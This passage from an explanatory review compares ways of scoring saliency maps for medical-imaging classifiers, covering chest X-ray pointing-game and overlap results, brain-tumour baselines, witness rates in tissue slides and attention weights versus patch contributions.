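| Finding | Patch scores, raw | Patch scores, scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
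|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Atelectasis | 0.389 | 0.490 | 0.406 | 0.870 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Edema | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Enlarged central chest | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.392 | 0.957 |
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
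| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The raw scores have the highest mean of the automatic methods, but much of their lead comes from lung lesions and pneumothorax, which are rare in the test set. The 95% interval for the raw scores on lung lesions runs from 0.267 to 0.824. Without lung lesions and pneumothorax, the mean is 0.44 for the raw scores, 0.49 for the scaled scores and 0.42 for Grad-CAM.

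The difference between the raw and scaled versions is also puzzling. Multiplying every patch score in a map by the same positive number cannot move the peak, so both versions should have the same hit rate for a single pass. Averaging shifted maps can move the peak, because each shift has its own probability, but the difference of 0.26 for support devices is surprisingly large.

Overlap gives a different ranking. On images where the finding was present and the map marked a region, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.238, Grad-CAM 0.227 and the scaled patch scores 0.168. When Wienholt and colleagues also counted missed findings and regions marked on images without the finding, the scaled patch scores ranked first with 0.069, followed by Grad-CAM++ with 0.054 and Grad-CAM with 0.052.

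These extra cases have an overlap of zero by definition, so dividing the second score by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of scored cases in which the method correctly marked something. That share is about 41% for the scaled patch scores and 23% for each Grad-CAM method. MedicalPatchNet's lead in the broader score seems to come from fewer false alarms and misses, not from more accurate regions.

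Grad-CAM's results also depend on the network. Its mean hit rate was 54% below the radiologists' on EfficientNetV2-S, compared with 29% on DenseNet121 in the original benchmark. The DenseNet121 maps were averages over several saved versions of the network, and a single version had a lower hit rate for six of the ten findings.

Radiologists' performance gives an upper reference for these scores, but a tester also needs a lower one, such as a random map or a fixed map that always marks the usual place for each finding. The fixed map could score well for an enlarged heart, which appears in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray.

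### Two baselines for brain tumours

Two brain-scan studies from 2026 report a baseline score for comparison. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a three-dimensional network to distinguish gliomas, tumours that grow within the brain tissue, from meningiomas, which grow outside it and press on it. The average tumour filled about 1.8% of the scanned volume, so a random map would score about 1.8% in the pointing game.

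They applied Grad-CAM at three depths of the network. At the deepest stage, the grid has only 4 × 4 × 4 cells, each filling 1.6% of the volume, nearly as much as an average tumour. For this stage, they trained a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the scan from the first network's features, and computed a full-resolution map through it. The table shows the results for 420 scans that the network classified correctly and confidently. The last column gives the result of a removal test, which is how much further the network's confidence fell when they replaced the top 10% of voxels instead of a random 10%.

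| Map | Pointing game, gliomas | Pointing game, meningiomas | Pointing game, all | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 32 × 32 × 32 cells | 31.3% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 0.233 |
| Grad-CAM, 16 × 16 × 16 cells | 5.7% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 0.291 |
| Grad-CAM, 8 × 8 × 8 cells | 20.7% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 0.072 |
| Decoder map | 91.2% | 67.4% | 80.2% | 0.217 |

The hit rate of 21.9% is about twelve times the chance value, so it is better than it looks on its own. That chance value may be too low, because part of the volume is empty space outside the brain. If the brain filled a third of the volume, a map that chose a random point inside it would score about 5.4%, close to the 6.4% of the middle Grad-CAM map.

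The decoder map's score of 80.2% is clearly above any such baseline, but the map may not explain the diagnosis. Its gradients come from the average brightness of the reconstructed scan, not from the score for either kind of tumour. Pagonis and colleagues argue that the features fed to the decoder still carry information about the class because they come from a network trained to classify tumours.

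Their tests suggest that most of the localisation comes from early, detailed features. The map still hit the tumour in 71.7% of scans when they set the deepest features to zero, but in only 8.6% when they instead removed the most detailed early features.

The glioma results also show that a map can locate the tumour well without marking voxels that have much influence on the prediction. Without the deepest features, the decoder map's peak still lay inside the glioma in 79.7% of scans, but replacing the voxels it marked lowered the network's confidence by only 0.006 more than replacing random ones. A control map made from the scan's brightness alone would show how much of the pointing score requires a classifier.

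Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, compare mass accuracy with the tumour's relative area. Across 47 patients, the tumour on average filled 0.109 of the image and contained 0.882 of the positive attribution. Treating these averages as coming from one image gives a contrast of about 61. The tumours fill a much larger share than in the other study, probably in part because Hsu and Yu scored two-dimensional slices instead of whole volumes.

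They also report chance values for their other tests. The peak lay inside the tumour in 97.6% of the slices, against 10.9% by chance, and within 15 pixels of it in 98.4%. The 15-pixel margin should raise the chance value to about 19% for a round tumour that fills 10.9% of a slice 240 pixels wide, but the conclusion would not change.

These high scores come from a network that Hsu and Yu trained on tumour outlines to label tumour pixels. Such a network very likely depends heavily on the tumour, so the scores are weak evidence about networks trained only on diagnoses. Attribution inside the tumour tended to be higher when the network outlined the tumour better (rank correlation 0.405). Hsu and Yu treat the scores as a check on plausibility, not as evidence that the maps are clinically valid.

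### Witness rates in tissue slides

A tissue slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, too large for most networks to process at once, so researchers usually cut it into patches and use multiple instance learning. The witness rate, here the share of patches that are cancerous in slides that contain cancer, is the target's average prevalence in those slides.

Camelyon16, a standard dataset of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, has detailed outlines of the cancer. *Multiple Instance Learning via Iterative Self-Paced Supervised Contrastive Learning* uses 400 slides with an average of 625 patches each, and reports that 95% of the patches are negative. If that figure includes patches from healthy slides, the witness rate in slides with cancer is higher than 5%. For example, it would be 10% if half the slides contained cancer.

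The witness rate also depends on how scattered the cancer is and on the rule for labelling patches. Suppose cancer covers the area of 16 of a slide's 625 patches. If it forms one block that exactly fills 16 patches, the witness rate is 2.6%. If it is split into 64 islands, each covering a quarter of a different patch, the rate is 10.2% when any cancer makes a patch positive, and zero when a positive patch has to be mostly cancer. Scoring individual cells instead of patches would avoid this ambiguity.

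An experimenter can change the witness rate without new slides by dropping patches. If a slide has 30 positive and 595 negative patches, dropping half of the negative ones raises the rate from 4.8% to 9.2%. Dropping half of the positive ones instead lowers it to 2.5%, but also removes half of the cancer, so the two changes differ in more than the witness rate.

The researchers varied the prevalence of positive patches and the number of patches per slide to compare their training method with others. They report that their method fine-tuned the network better than the alternatives they tried across a wide range of these settings. The comparison helps in choosing a training method, but it cannot isolate the effect of prevalence on an explanation, because changing the training slides also changes the network.

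They explain this with a common training technique, which teaches a network to give different patches different internal representations by pushing each patch away from others chosen at random. If 95% of patches are negative (healthy), about 90% of random pairs contain two negative patches and fewer than 10% contain one of each kind. Training then mostly teaches the network to separate healthy patches from each other. If half of the patches were positive, half of the pairs would be mixed.

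Their remedy uses the network's provisional patch labels to choose the pairs. On the Camelyon16 test slides, it increased the average distance between the representations of positive and negative patches from 2.11 to 2.43, and reduced the spread among negative patches from 1.48 to 0.85. Repeating the process also improved how well the network ranked positive patches above negative ones. The cancer outlines stayed the same throughout, so localisation improved because the network had improved. A drop in patch-level localisation at a low witness rate could likewise come from a network that had failed to learn to recognise cancer.

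Dropping patches only at test time would avoid this problem. If the network scores each patch separately, removing some patches doesn't change the scores of the others. Random removal would then change precision but not the expected area under the ROC curve. For example, if a threshold marks 80% of positive patches and 10% of negative ones, precision is 0.30 at a witness rate of 5% and 0.67 at 20%.

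Scatter also affects these scores differently from the scores of Grad-CAM maps. A network that processes patches or cells separately cannot blur one patch's score into the next, so widely separated cancer cells are not necessarily harder to localise than a cluster. Scatter can still affect the scores if the network combines neighbouring patches before scoring them, or if many patches contain only a trace of cancer.

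### Attention weights and patch outputs

Many networks for tissue slides average the patches according to attention weights. Used as a map, these weights show how much the network draws on a patch, not whether the patch counts for or against cancer. The contribution to the slide's score comes from multiplying the weight by the patch's own output:

slide score = sum of (attention weight × patch output)

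An attention map can even be the reverse of a correct one. In an invented example, a slide has one cancerous patch and nine healthy ones, and the network predicts cancer if the slide's score is above zero.

| Patch | Attention weight | Patch output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancerous | 0.036 | 60 | 2.14 |
| Each healthy patch | 0.107 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to 1.66, so the network correctly predicts cancer. It would also correctly classify a slide with only healthy patches, which would score −0.5. Yet every healthy patch gets three times as much attention as the cancerous one. The area under the ROC curve for finding the cancerous patch is 0 for the attention weights and 1 for both the patch outputs and the contributions. A tester who saw only the attention map would conclude that the network had relied on the wrong patches.

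MedicalPatchNet avoids this ambiguity by giving every patch the same weight. Wienholt and colleagues describe it as a restricted form of multiple instance learning. The restriction prevents the network from combining evidence from distant patches before averaging. Their example is pulmonary congestion, which may require a doctor to consider an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs.

### Does the network use the marked lesion?

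All of these scores treat the expert's outline as the correct answer, but a network trained on diagnoses can use anything that predicts them. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a fracture detector trained on X-rays in which every fracture comes with the marker "R" and every healthy bone with "L". A method that correctly highlighted the marker would never hit a fracture, so it would score lower than a method that highlighted random bones and sometimes hit a fracture by chance.

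MedicalPatchNet and an ordinary network both wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax in a real X-ray that showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. MedicalPatchNet's map and the ordinary network's three maps all pointed to the tube. In the pointing game, pointing to a tube outside the outlined pneumothorax would count as a miss, even if the network relied on the tube.

A network can also rely on real signs of disease that lie outside the outline or fill only part of it. To diagnose a pneumothorax, radiologists look for the absence of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest. Radiologists usually outline the whole enlarged heart, but a network may need only its borders. This could explain part of the large gap between the maps and the radiologists for that finding.

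The brain-tumour classifier's data have a similar problem. The gliomas and meningiomas came from separate collections, and even healthy tissue differed in brightness between the collections. Tumour volume alone could separate the classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. Pagonis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the classifier used information from outside the tumour.

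The CheXlocalize researchers conclude that poor localisation can come from the network, the attribution method or both, and that the cause cannot be identified from the scores. MedicalPatchNet partly solves this problem because its unsmoothed patch scores are each patch's exact contribution. A peak in a patch entirely outside the outlined lesion therefore means that the network's strongest evidence lies outside the lesion. A peak in a patch that the lesion only partly fills is less informative, because the map does not show which part of the patch mattered.

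Clinicians have good reason to compare maps with lesions, even though the network may use something else. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know whether it depends on the disease or on a chest tube, and a map that points away from the lesion is a reason to investigate. But the CheXlocalize researchers warn that a faulty map could lead a hospital to reject a sound network. A more direct check would be to cover the lesion and the tube in turn and measure how much the prediction changes, provided the edited X-rays still resemble the images the network was trained on.
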